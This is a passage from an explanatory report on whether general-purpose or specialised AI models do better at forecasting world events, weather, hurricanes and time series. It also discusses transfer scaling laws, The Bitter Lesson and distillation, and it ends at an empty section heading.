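The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and easier for AI to win. On 5 September 2026 bots took first, second and fifth places, the first time an AI had won. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months. Because the cup has about fifty questions, the order of the top places also depends a good deal on luck.

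### How much is specialisation worth?

Metaculus enters plain bots of its own, so the model's effect can be separated from the scaffold's. Each bot searches the news and gives the results to a general model with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The bot runs this five times and combines the forecasts.

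For the first year, the choice of model mattered most. A plain bot using OpenAI's o1 won the contest in early 2025, and one using o3 came second of 96 in the next contest. In experiments, changing the prompt also failed to make a weaker model perform as well as a leading one. By autumn 2025, when nearly all developers used leading models, the best standard plain bot finished 14th of 134, and in spring 2026 it finished 18th of 173. Metaculus concluded from its autumn survey of developers that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone has a strong model.

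Metaculus converted that difference into time. In autumn 2025 the top five bots scored 5 to 11 points per question more than a plain bot with the same model. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so

5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months and 11 / 0.9 ≈ 12.2 months,

with a midpoint of about nine months. This probably overstates the value of a typical good scaffold, because Metaculus picked the five bots after seeing the results, and the best of 134 entries will include some lucky ones. But the plain bots already search and average, so the figure also leaves out whatever those steps are worth.

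The plain bots may have ranked lower in spring 2026 partly because their competitors used newer models. The best plain bot used GPT-5.1, and Metaculus did not change its bots during the season. Nine of the ten top developers who answered its survey used GPT-5.4.

By November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasters. He expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. Both estimates put the specialised forecasters' advantage at months of progress in general models, so a developer who stopped updating the underlying model would soon lose it. The estimates are rough and use different comparisons, so they don't show that the advantage is shrinking.

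Most of the "specialised" systems in this comparison are scaffolds around general models. Some also supply hard-to-get information: Mantic, a British startup, gives its system paywalled data, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits by their track records. None of this seems to require a large company. Jeffrey Liang spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the bot that won the September cup, where it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

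### Models trained to forecast

Some developers also change the model's weights by training it on questions whose outcomes are known. They give the model only information from before the outcome and reward it when its probability is close to what happened, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B scored 0.179 (lower is better) on Metaculus questions held back from its training. Qwen3-235B, a general model about seven times its size, scored 0.211 with ordinary prompting. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's general model with public weights, in a similar way. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a Metaculus scale where higher is better, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Metaculus concludes that such training can bring small models close to the previous generation of leading models, but that none had matched the best models of its time.

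These tests used past events, so they are vulnerable to leakage. An article that a search engine dates to March may contain a correction from June, and an outcome the model has already learned can still influence its forecast. Live results are more convincing. Metaculus mentions that Foresight-32B reached first place on the live sports questions of Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark.

The evidence supports narrow training as a way to improve a model of a given size with little compute. It does not show that general training is unnecessary, because all of these models started from one that could already process text about politics, economics and sport.

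### Conditional and long-range questions

Decision-makers often need to know what will happen if they choose one policy over another. AI systems have been worse at such conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found a significant weakness when it tested them in about late 2025. Its researchers told Alexander that they still expected AI to trail top superforecasters on these questions, and they are preparing a new benchmark.

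A related weakness appeared in 2024, when Karger and colleagues also asked models about combinations of two events, such as the probability that both would happen. On ordinary questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.026 better than the best model's. With the combinations included, the gap grew to 0.054 (0.076 against 0.130 for GPT-4o). The superforecasters did not forecast the combinations themselves, so Karger and colleagues estimated their answers by multiplying their forecasts for the separate events, which understates how well people could do. Combined and conditional probabilities are connected by the formula

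P(B if A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Suppose a recession has a 40% chance, a government's defeat has a 30% chance, and both together have a 24% chance. The chance of defeat in a recession is then 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%. A model that treats the events as unrelated would put the chance of both at 0.40 × 0.30, or 12%, and would wrongly leave the chance of defeat in a recession at 30%.

A conditional forecast can be correct even if the condition doesn't cause the outcome. As Alexander points out, a bad economy could help the opposition win an election and then continue afterward, so the victory would predict economic trouble without causing it. The institute's researchers are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

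Both people and AI systems have also struggled to forecast AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. Forecasts over several years remain almost untested because capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

### Is there a human-level ceiling?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people worked in teams with simple automated tools. The essay argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that skilled people are already close to the limit of achievable accuracy. If so, their expected Brier score for an event with true probability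 p is already close to p(1 − p), the lowest possible.

Results up to December 2026 fit this prediction. The leading systems are level with top human teams, and no contest has shown them to be clearly ahead. But a system on its way to surpassing humans would also reach parity first, and AI went from the level of the general public to that of top human teams in two years.

It is hard to tell how much forecasts can still improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives an example from sport, where adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which side was at home improved its predictions by 0.8 percentage points. The prediction market did another 0.4 points better. Small gains in accuracy can therefore reflect a lot of extra knowledge, although sports leagues try to keep results uncertain and politics may be more predictable.

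AI may also have some room to improve on human forecasts of politics. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville thinks an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. If such research regularly finds information that human teams miss, AI could outperform them without having better judgement.

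A fair test of the prediction would give human teams time to discuss and update their forecasts, use only geopolitical questions, and fix in advance how large a lead counts as meaningful. It would also need many questions. Given the spread of scores in Metaculus's spring contest, 99 questions are enough to reliably detect a lead of about five points, but detecting a two-point lead would take about 650. The rules on AI tools also matter, because the results of a human team using a current model would be hard to count as evidence for human forecasting alone. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

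Even if accuracy has a ceiling, human forecasters would still face competition on price. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

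## Weather and time series: forecasting without language models

Weather, sales and electricity demand leave long numerical records, unlike elections and wars. Developers have trained large models on those records, without text, and these models now outperform much of the older forecasting software.

### How a model learns the weather

AI weather models are trained mostly on reanalyses, or reconstructions of past weather. Scientists produce a reanalysis by combining old observations with a physics-based weather model, which fills gaps in the observations. Most leading AI weather models were trained on a reanalysis called ERA5, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. ERA5 comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts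 to national weather services.

In a typical design, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. The reanalysis supplies the correct answer for training. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as input. If Xₜ is the state at step t, the model draws each new state from

P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₂),

and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast. In the hurricane model that Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe, each state has 84 values, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for each of about a million points on the globe. Errors can build up over the steps, as they do in driving models that imitate people. The team therefore trained the network on chains of predictions covering up to three days, as well as on single steps.

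A physics-based model also moves forward in steps, but it calculates each one from equations for motion and heat. More computing power improves its accuracy, but *GraphCast* (2022) notes that such a model cannot learn directly from records of past weather. A learned model can, and it runs in minutes or seconds, though its forecasts are harder to explain. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that he does not know why Google DeepMind's model gets the right answer, and that this makes him a little uncomfortable.

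### From one forecast to many

Learned models began to match the best physics-based forecasts in 2022 and 2023. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* introduced Pangu-Weather, a model trained on 39 years of ERA5 weather data. Its five-day forecast of the pressure pattern about five kilometres up had 11% less error than that of ECMWF's physics-based model and took 1.4 seconds on one chip. Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate physics-based system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

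These early models gave a single forecast, which their training tended to blur. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of an island, a model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, a weak storm spread across both paths. Weather services avoid this problem by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one possible outcome.

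GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, produces ensembles by diffusion, refining random noise into a plausible weather state at each step. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, replaced diffusion with a faster method. They feed random numbers into the network to vary its behaviour slightly, so that each run gives a different forecast. They train it on the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature:

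CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Here y is the observed outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. The first term penalises forecasts far from the outcome. The second lowers the score when the draws are spread out, so a model does not improve its score by collapsing all its forecasts into one average. As with the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

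### What weather services run now

ECMWF put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation in February 2025. A version that produces 51 forecasts at a time followed in July (ECMWF, 2025). Both run alongside the physics-based system. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS typically has errors 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model's in the medium range. For rain, the improvement amounts to half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better, but underestimates their strength.

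AIFS still depends on the system it outperforms, because each forecast starts from the physics-based system's estimate of current conditions. This caused trouble soon after the launch, when AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system. In its slides, ECMWF (2026) calls the problem "Rain Pox" and traces it partly to an upgrade of the physics-based system that changed the starting values for soil moisture. A physical model would have been less vulnerable to such a change, since its equations hold for values outside AIFS's training data. ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system again on 12 May 2026 and released a new version of AIFS the same day. According to ECMWF (2026), this version also forecasts waves and snow cover, both better than the physics-based system does.

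The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three AI-based systems in December 2025. It made the first, AIGFS, by fine-tuning a single-task weather model from Google DeepMind (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). A 16-day AIGFS forecast needs 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart, not counting training (Jacobs, *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*). The second system produces ensembles, and the third combines those with physics-based ones. In early tests, the combination consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensemble (insideHPC, 2025, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*). The physics-based forecasts therefore still contain information that the AI forecasts miss.

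Researchers are also trying to remove the dependence on physics-based models. ECMWF has trained a version of AIFS directly on observations and used it to reconstruct the weather from 1981 to 2022 in a single working day. The reconstruction captured large-scale patterns well but smoothed some details and underestimated hurricane strength. ECMWF intends to keep conventional reanalyses as the standard training data.

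### One model for everyday weather and hurricanes

Before AI, hurricane forecasters used different physics-based models to predict a storm's track and its wind speed. Global models gave the best tracks because winds across a whole ocean steer a storm. Specialised regional models such as NOAA's HAFS gave better estimates of wind speed, which depends on processes near the storm's core that are too small for a global grid to capture.

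Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones does both jobs with one global model. Alet and colleagues trained it on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a database of only about 10 megabytes covering nearly 5,000 past storms. They combined the two by turning each storm record into extra layers on the global map. One layer marks where a storm's centre is likely to be, and others give properties such as its maximum wind speed. The network learns to predict these layers along with the rest of the weather, and a separate program extracts each storm's path from them.

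In Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's five-day forecasts of storm position were off by an average of 230 kilometres for storms in 2023 and 2024, compared with 335 kilometres for GenCast and 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those from HAFS. Averaged over track, strength and size, its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The paper equates this gain with roughly a decade of earlier progress.

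A global model therefore beat a specialised one at the task the specialised model was built for, even though the global model's grid was too coarse to show the core of a storm. But the small storm database was important, because training on it alongside the weather data improved long-range track forecasts by about six hours. With coarse weather data alone, the model would have learned to underestimate peak winds. AIFS does underestimate them, and ECMWF has built a second learned model to correct this.

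Speed also makes much larger ensembles practical. If an outcome has a 1% chance, an ensemble of 50 forecasts will miss it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). An ensemble of 1,000 will almost never miss it, if the model gives it the right probability. In 2026 Google DeepMind began running 1,000 scenarios for each storm.

### The 2026 season against official forecasts

Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compare many models before writing its official forecasts. In 2025, its first season in use, Google's model had an average five-day track error of 165 nautical miles across 13 Atlantic storms, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model. These are McNoldy's preliminary figures, reported in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025). Google's model was also more accurate than the NHC's official forecasts.

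The Google model kept that lead in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through 6 September, the model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's. Its forecasts of storm strength were only as accurate as the official ones, and an NHC method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better. The figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and a co-author of the *Nature* paper on the model. They cover the Pacific as well as the Atlantic, where the season's only hurricane, Isaias, did not form until October. The model predicted from the start that Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted a track towards Louisiana.

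Official forecasts need to be steady as well as accurate, and average error does not measure steadiness. Because evacuations are costly, the NHC changes its predicted track gradually, even at some loss of accuracy. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, the Google model had the lowest overall track error, but its predictions jumped around from run to run. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. ECMWF's advisers found machine-learning forecasts less jumpy than physics-based ones, so this is not a general fault of AI models.

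The NHC now includes the Google model in some of its blends. In a test by Alet and colleagues, adding it to a standard blend improved track forecasts by 28% on average and strength forecasts by 6%. At longer range, the existing blend predicted strength better than the Google model did alone, so replacing the physics-based models with it would have made those forecasts worse.

### Aurora and the value of broader data

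Google DeepMind's hurricane model performs a broad range of tasks, but nearly all of its training data describe the atmosphere in the same format. Microsoft's Aurora, published in *Nature* in 2025, is a domain foundation model because its developers pretrained it on more varied data and then fine-tuned it for separate tasks. The pretraining data combined reanalysis with climate simulations and the output of several forecasting systems, which differ in resolution and variables. The tasks include predicting air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclone paths, as Science News' *A new AI-based weather tool surpasses current forecasts* describes.

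The developers also measured what the extra data added by pretraining versions of Aurora on different mixtures and comparing their six-hour forecasts before any fine-tuning. Adding climate simulations to ERA5 reduced the error for almost every variable, even though the test used ERA5, and the broadest mixture gave the best results overall. Simulations contain errors, but they cover far more weather than the historical record does. The comparison supports broad training within Earth science, but it provides no evidence about general-purpose training because none of the added data came from the web or books.

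### Models for any series of numbers

A retailer with 10,000 products traditionally fitted a statistical model to each product's sales history or trained a neural network on all the histories. Developers now pretrain time-series foundation models on very large collections of series from many fields, and a user can then supply a new series and get a forecast without further training.

Google's TimesFM works much like a language model. It divides a series into short stretches of numbers, predicts the next stretch and adds it to the input. Amazon's Chronos-2 can also use several related series together, such as a product's sales and its price. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Chronos-2 gives related series the same group label and shares information within each group. Few public datasets contain enough related series to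 teach this, so the developers built artificial groups by making single series depend on one another. The output is a range of values with probabilities, which a shop can use to decide how much spare stock to hold.

One public test is GIFT-Eval, whose leaderboard also includes statistical methods and neural networks trained separately on each dataset. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model leads there on both win rate, the share of comparisons in which it beats a rival, and skill score. A standard form of the skill score is

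skill = 1 − (∏ Eᵢ / Bᵢ)^(1/n),

where Eᵢ is the model's error on task i, Bᵢ is the error of a simple baseline and n is the number of tasks. A model that halved the baseline's error on every task would score 0.5. Chronos-2 also leads on a second benchmark, made up of series with short histories, where sharing information between series helped most. It takes less than a second to forecast 100 series on one graphics chip.

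Pretrained models have therefore become a strong default, particularly for a new product or a business without a forecasting team. But a company with years of its own data and unusual patterns, such as sales driven by private promotions, may still do better with a model it trains itself, even if pretrained models score higher on average in benchmarks.

### Taking the language model out

Some researchers instead put general language models inside their forecasting systems, reasoning that a network that had learned the order of words might also recognise order in numbers. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* by removing the language model from such systems.

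The researchers chose three popular methods, one built on LLaMA and two on GPT-2. In each, a first layer converts the numbers into input for the language model, and a final layer turns the model's output into a forecast. The researchers made three simpler versions of each method. One removed the language model, and the other two replaced it with either a small attention layer or a small transformer block, with random starting weights. They trained every version on 13 datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, flu cases and cash withdrawals, and measured the error in two ways, which gave 26 comparisons per method.

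| Method | Best simpler version won, of 26 comparisons | Datasets with lower / equal / higher absolute error after simply removing the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM (LLaMA) | 26 | 8 / 0 / 5 |
| CALF (GPT-2) | 22 | 10 / 1 / 2 |
| OneFitsAll (GPT-2) | 19 | 7 / 1 / 5 |

The middle column favours the simpler versions, because the best of three gets three chances to win. The last column, calculated from the published errors, is a fairer comparison. Removing the language model lowered the error more often than it raised it, and the largest increase was about 8%. In the clearest case, Time-LLM, replacing the model's 6.6 billion parameters with a small transformer block lowered the absolute error on 10 of the 13 datasets. On weather data, training took about 50 hours with the language model and two minutes without it.

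Tan and colleagues also tested whether the language training was useful. In CALF, they replaced GPT-2's pretrained weights with random ones and trained both versions on the numerical data. The random version gave the best result in 8 of 16 comparisons and the pretrained one in 3. With a tenth of the training data, when general knowledge might be expected to help most, Time-LLM did about as well with LLaMA as without it.

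The study used small or early language models and gave them hardly any text about what the numbers meant. Tan and colleagues suggested that language models would be more useful where forecasting requires reading. In a separate 2024 study, Merrill and colleagues found that language models had only modest success in using written context to improve a forecast. *Context is Key*, by Williams and colleagues, reported better results later that year. Its 71 tasks pair a series with text that matters to the forecast, such as a notice that a cash machine will be out of service. Prompting a large general model with both the numbers and the text beat the statistical methods and time-series foundation models in the study. Those methods and models could not use the text, so the result does not contradict Tan and colleagues' finding. A language model adds little to a forecast unless some of the relevant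 information is in text.

### General models as users of these forecasts

General-purpose models have not replaced learned weather models. The weather services that use AI run models trained on weather data, alongside physics-based models. In *Exploring future forecasting*, the UK's Met Office describes AI as a complement to physics-based models, which still underpin its severe weather warnings. It uses Google's newest weather model, WeatherNext 3, only in experiments.

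A general assistant can use a specialised forecast without being able to produce one. Google plans to use WeatherNext 3 to improve the weather information in Gemini, Search and Maps, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026). An assistant connected in this way could answer a question in ordinary language by looking up the forecast and explaining what it means for a flight or a harvest. Similarly, in sales forecasting, an assistant could read about a planned promotion and pass the dates and discounts to a model such as Chronos-2, which would make the forecast.

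## Where general models displaced specialised ones, and why

General-purpose models now do best in some of the seven cases, while in others the leading system learned mainly from one field's data. The table lists the answers to the first section's four questions for each case. The last column is partly judgement, because some cases are still close.

| Case | Pretraining data | What it replaced | What stayed specialised | How much it acts on its own | Kind of winner |
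|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driving, plus web data through Gemini | A modular pipeline | Lidar, radar, maps, validation layer | Drives with nobody at the wheel | Domain foundation model |
| Other end-to-end driving | Mostly driving; web data at Nvidia | Separate modules and handwritten planning code | Path decoders, safety checks | Drives, often under supervision | Domain foundation model |
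| Medical language models | Most of the public web | Models tuned for medicine | Selected sources and search | Answers questions | General-purpose model, often with a scaffold |
| Diagnostic agents | Most of the public web | Medically tuned models in earlier agents | Prompts, roles, hospital tools | Chooses questions and tests, mostly in simulations | General-purpose model with a scaffold |
| Medical imaging | Labelled scans; hospital archives for newer models | Most second readings in one screening trial | Nearly everything | Scores or flags scans for a doctor | Task-specific system |
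| World events | Most of the public web | Nothing yet; it matches top human forecasters | Search, averaging, corrections | Searches, then returns a probability | General-purpose model with a scaffold |
| Weather and time series | Weather records; collections of number series | Part of physics-based forecasting; separate statistical models | Starting conditions, storm records | Returns a forecast | Task-specific system for weather; domain foundation model for time series |

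General-purpose models lead in the three cases where most of the information is text. In the cases where most of it comes from sensors or instruments, the leading systems were trained mostly on driving logs, scans or weather records. Tesla's network is hard to classify because it was trained on a very wide range of driving, but for a single task.

Hospital records are the hardest case for this pattern, because general-purpose models still handle them poorly even though they are text. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lang1, a family of small language models built at NYU Langone. Researchers at the same hospital system also found that general models were better than clinical products at answering doctors' questions. The Lang1 study tested models on five predictions from patients' notes, such as whether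 someone would return to hospital within 30 days or an insurer would refuse a claim. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models had AUCs of 36.6% to 71.7% on four of the five tasks, where 50% is chance. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%.

*ReMedi* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted deaths with 49.3% accuracy when asked to answer directly, because it gave nearly every patient the same answer. Its accuracy rose to 68% when it was prompted to reason first, so the direct-answer prompt caused part of the failure.

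The web has plenty of articles about why patients return to hospital, but very few complete records showing which patients did. Whether a general model displaces a specialised one therefore seems to depend more on whether the public web contains similar examples than on whether the information is text. Even so, about 89% of Lang1's training data was general text, since it combined 627 billion tokens from the internet with 80 billion tokens of hospital notes.

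### How much data pretraining can replace

Transfer is the improvement that training on one kind of data brings to a task involving another. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured it by training language models to predict Python code. Some models saw only Python, while others trained on ordinary text first. The team then worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, without the text, to do equally well. When Python was scarce, this amount followed a simple formula:

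effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (model size)^β.

Data are in characters and model size is in parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Suppose a developer has a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel. The formula gives

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

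Pretraining on text therefore helped as much as adding about 475 times the developer's Python data would have. The team's measured curve for this model gives a figure nearer 1,000, so the formula is a rough guide for any single model.

The advantage shrinks as the developer collects more data. With 30 million characters of Python, the multiplier falls from 475 to about 11. By the same logic, a pretrained model should help a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans far more than it helps Waymo, whose internal planning dataset covers 203,117 hours of driving, according to Hwang and colleagues.

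Pretraining transfers better when its data resemble the target data. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. The same example then gives about 545 million characters, nearly four times as much. A domain foundation model may have a similar advantage over one trained only on web data.

Pretraining can also do harm. Hernandez and colleagues found that small models trained on plenty of Python performed worse if they had trained on text first, as though the earlier training had made their weights less able to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in a model with 1 billion parameters. After the same fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on some tests than the version stopped at 2.3 trillion. Longer pretraining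 had made the model's weights more sensitive to later changes. The team did not see this in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

### What later work has found about transfer

The constants above come from one target, Python, and nobody should expect them to hold for X-rays or traffic. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on five very different datasets and fitted another formula to its error L:

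L = (A / p^a + G) / f^b + E.

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is error that no training can remove. As p grows, A / p^a shrinks towards zero but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, remains. When G is large, the developer needs more data from the task itself, because extra pretraining soon stops helping. G was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented world. It was only 0.55 for a cat's genome, which Barnett attributes to the sequence having little learnable structure, so a small gap does not always mean that pretraining taught the model much about the task.

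Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, trained networks to fill in hidden parts of scans. For learning about abdominal MRI, 100 abdominal CT scans helped as much as about 56 MRI scans. For learning about abdominal CT, 100 MRI scans helped as much as 42 CT scans. For head-and-neck PET, 100 CT scans helped only as much as four PET scans. The best training mixture at one budget was 56% PET, since almost nothing else could substitute for it. This is consistent with the poor performance on PET scans of DINOv3, the encoder trained on everyday pictures.

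Pretrained weights can speed up learning even if they contain no useful knowledge of the task. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) tested a general time-series model, MOMENT, on signals from optical pulse sensors. Its features were no better for the task than those of a network with random weights. But when training continued on pulse data, starting from MOMENT's weights gave better early results on about 12 of 15 tasks. This effect could partly explain EMMA's gain from Gemini's weights.

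### Rare events, shared costs and better base models

Broad training should help most with events that are rare in a specialised model's data. A fleet may drive for years without meeting a ladder on a freeway, but the web has many pictures of ladders. Hwang and colleagues show EMMA slowing down for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. They chose that example, so it isn't evidence of how often the model would get such cases right.

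Broad models also spread one training cost over many uses. Suppose a broad model costs F to train and a to adapt to each task, while a separate system costs s per task. The broad model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

F / (s − a).

If F is 100, s is 10 and a is 1, this happens at the twelfth task. Nvidia says Alpamayo 2 Super can be reused in this way to train smaller models, evaluate driving and label data, or as the starting point for a new task. A hospital or startup that rents a general-purpose model shares F with the developer's other customers, so it can save money even on a single task.

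Customers of a general model also benefit when its developer improves it. In diagnostic interviews, a newer Gemini with a simple prompt outperformed an older one with medical tuning, and in forecasting a good scaffold is equivalent to only months of progress in the base model. The base model matters in driving too. Hwang and colleagues built EMMA on both Gemini and PaLI-X, an earlier Google vision-language model. The Gemini version had a five-second planning error of 0.681 metres, compared with 0.797 for the PaLI-X version. Further training on Waymo's internal driving data reduced the errors to 0.610 and 0.680 metres respectively, narrowing the gap by about 40%.

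### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He means search and learning, which he contrasts with building researchers' own understanding of a subject into a system. Built-in knowledge helps at first, he argues, but progress then levels off, and a method that can use ever cheaper computation overtakes it. People often cite the essay as a reason to expect general models to beat narrow ones, but Sutton's claim is about general methods rather than general models.

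"General" here describes the method, and the finished system can still be narrow. Sutton's first example, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 through massive search, could only play chess. His other examples are Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

The learned weather models and the driving planner that Apple trained through self-play fit the lesson well, but they are not general-purpose models. Waymo makes much the same argument for its larger models, which learn what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". GPT-4's win over Med-PaLM 2 is a poor test of the lesson because both models learned from enormous amounts of text.

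Sutton's lesson applies more to scaffolds, because they contain people's ideas of how a doctor or forecaster should work. As Sutton would predict, AMIE's agents added little to text consultations once the base model improved. However, his essay does not clearly support language models. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton in 2025, they first discussed whether such models are a dead end.

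### Where specialisation still pays

Hospital notes, scans and driving logs are mostly private, so a general model cannot learn from them unless their owner supplies them. Developers usually fine-tune a model on such data, but *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, suggests adding it earlier, during pretraining. The researchers mixed 300 million tokens from one field into 200 billion tokens of pretraining, repeating the specialised tokens so that they made up to 5% of the total, and then fine-tuned on the same specialised data.

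On mathematical proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the proofs mixed with general text before fine-tuning beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained on them only in fine-tuning. The same method closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes on written music, and 23% on chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text. During fine-tuning alone, models began to memorise the specialist data after about five passes. When it was mixed with general text, models could train on it more than 30 times and still overfit less afterwards. The best specialist model in this experiment therefore also needed broad training.

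Nvidia, like Waymo, finds it hard to run large vision-language models fast enough in a car. The weights of its Alpamayo 1.5 model alone take up 22 gigabytes, and the model needs a graphics chip with at least 24 gigabytes of memory.

General models also tend to be weaker when the output must be an exact position or quantity. EMMA writes coordinates as text, and Hwang and colleagues found that it mapped lanes up to 10% better when they put punctuation and the word "and" between the numbers. They attribute this to Gemini's training on language. A system designed for geometry would not need these separators, because they don't change the lane's shape.

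Finally, safety-critical systems need testing, which is easier when a system has a stated use, such as the named conditions for which the FDA clears imaging products. Regular upgrades to the base model help a forecaster, but they can be a burden in safety-critical systems because each upgrade may change the errors and require new tests. Waymo also uses a specialised component, its detailed maps, to give engineers a head start on validating the system in a new city.

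### Broad training, narrow deployment

Many developers combine breadth and specialisation by training a large, general model first and then distilling a small, specialised one from it. Waymo and Nvidia make their cars' onboard models this way.

A teacher model can give a student model more information than a plain label does. In a language model, the label for each position is the single word that came next. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible word, so the student also learns which wrong answers were nearly right.

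In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to work out when distilling a small "student" model from a larger "teacher" is more efficient than training it directly. With enough data and computing power, a small model trained directly does at least as well as a distilled one. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget is below a limit that rises with the student's size. A company that has no teacher and needs only one small model should therefore train it directly.

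Waymo meets the condition about the teacher, because it adapts one foundation model for driving, simulation and evaluation. Waymo says its students improve faster with scale when it trains large teachers first, though it has published no figures. Busbridge and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the student is too limited to imitate it. A developer with a small onboard computer may therefore gain little from making the teacher ever larger.

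Developers can also specialise a model without shrinking it. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) starts with one general model, makes copies and continues training each on a different group of texts. Among models with 2.7 billion parameters, splitting the texts into 64 domains gave the best results. The researchers still preferred 16 for practical use, because maintaining 64 models and sending each question to the right one can be expensive.

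## Broad pretraining versus general agency

In the seven cases, the most broadly trained systems act less independently than some narrower ones. General-purpose models lead at answering medical questions and match top human forecasters, but they mostly return text or a probability for a person to use. The driverless systems that carry passengers through traffic learned mainly from driving. Researchers disagree about whether general models will remain less independent as developers give them more tools and longer tasks.

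### Broad knowledge without goals

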